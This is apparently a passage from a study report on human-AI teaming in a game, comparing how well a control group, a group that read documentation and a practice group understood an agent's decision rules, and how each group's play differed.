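| choose a distant cluster or a single nearby target? | 45% correct | 60% | 47% |
| make detours to targets on its way to an assigned area? | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| favour a quarter with six more targets than the others? | 30% | 45% | 47% |

Fewer than half of the readers answered the last question correctly, although their document covered the agent's decision-making algorithms. Most participants found the document's formulas too complex to use during the game. A tree with two or three leaves is much easier to remember, but an agent that follows one takes very little into account.

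People also gave themselves few chances to learn these rules by watching the agent. In every group, they spent more than 70% of the time in a mode where they set the agent's priorities themselves, so they rarely saw what it would have chosen on its own.

Average scores per round were nearly the same, at 1,275 for the control group, 1,287 for the readers and 1,295 for those who had practised. But what people knew affected how they played. The agent's aircraft took less damage from weapons, and both prepared groups more often sent it to identify the weapons (p = 0.021). The control group moved towards this strategy in later rounds. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the agent, which was safe but ruled out the bonus for finishing early.

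The practice group used the agent's automatic mode more than the other groups did in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). Six people in the other groups avoided it because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment when points were at stake. The practice group also reported more effort (p = 0.016) and frustration (p = 0.027) than the others.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration, but they did not test the combination. The players who edited trees had something close to it, since they could read the policy, play with the teammate and try out changes. Giving them a longer version of this quiz would be a simple way to test whether the combination improves understanding.
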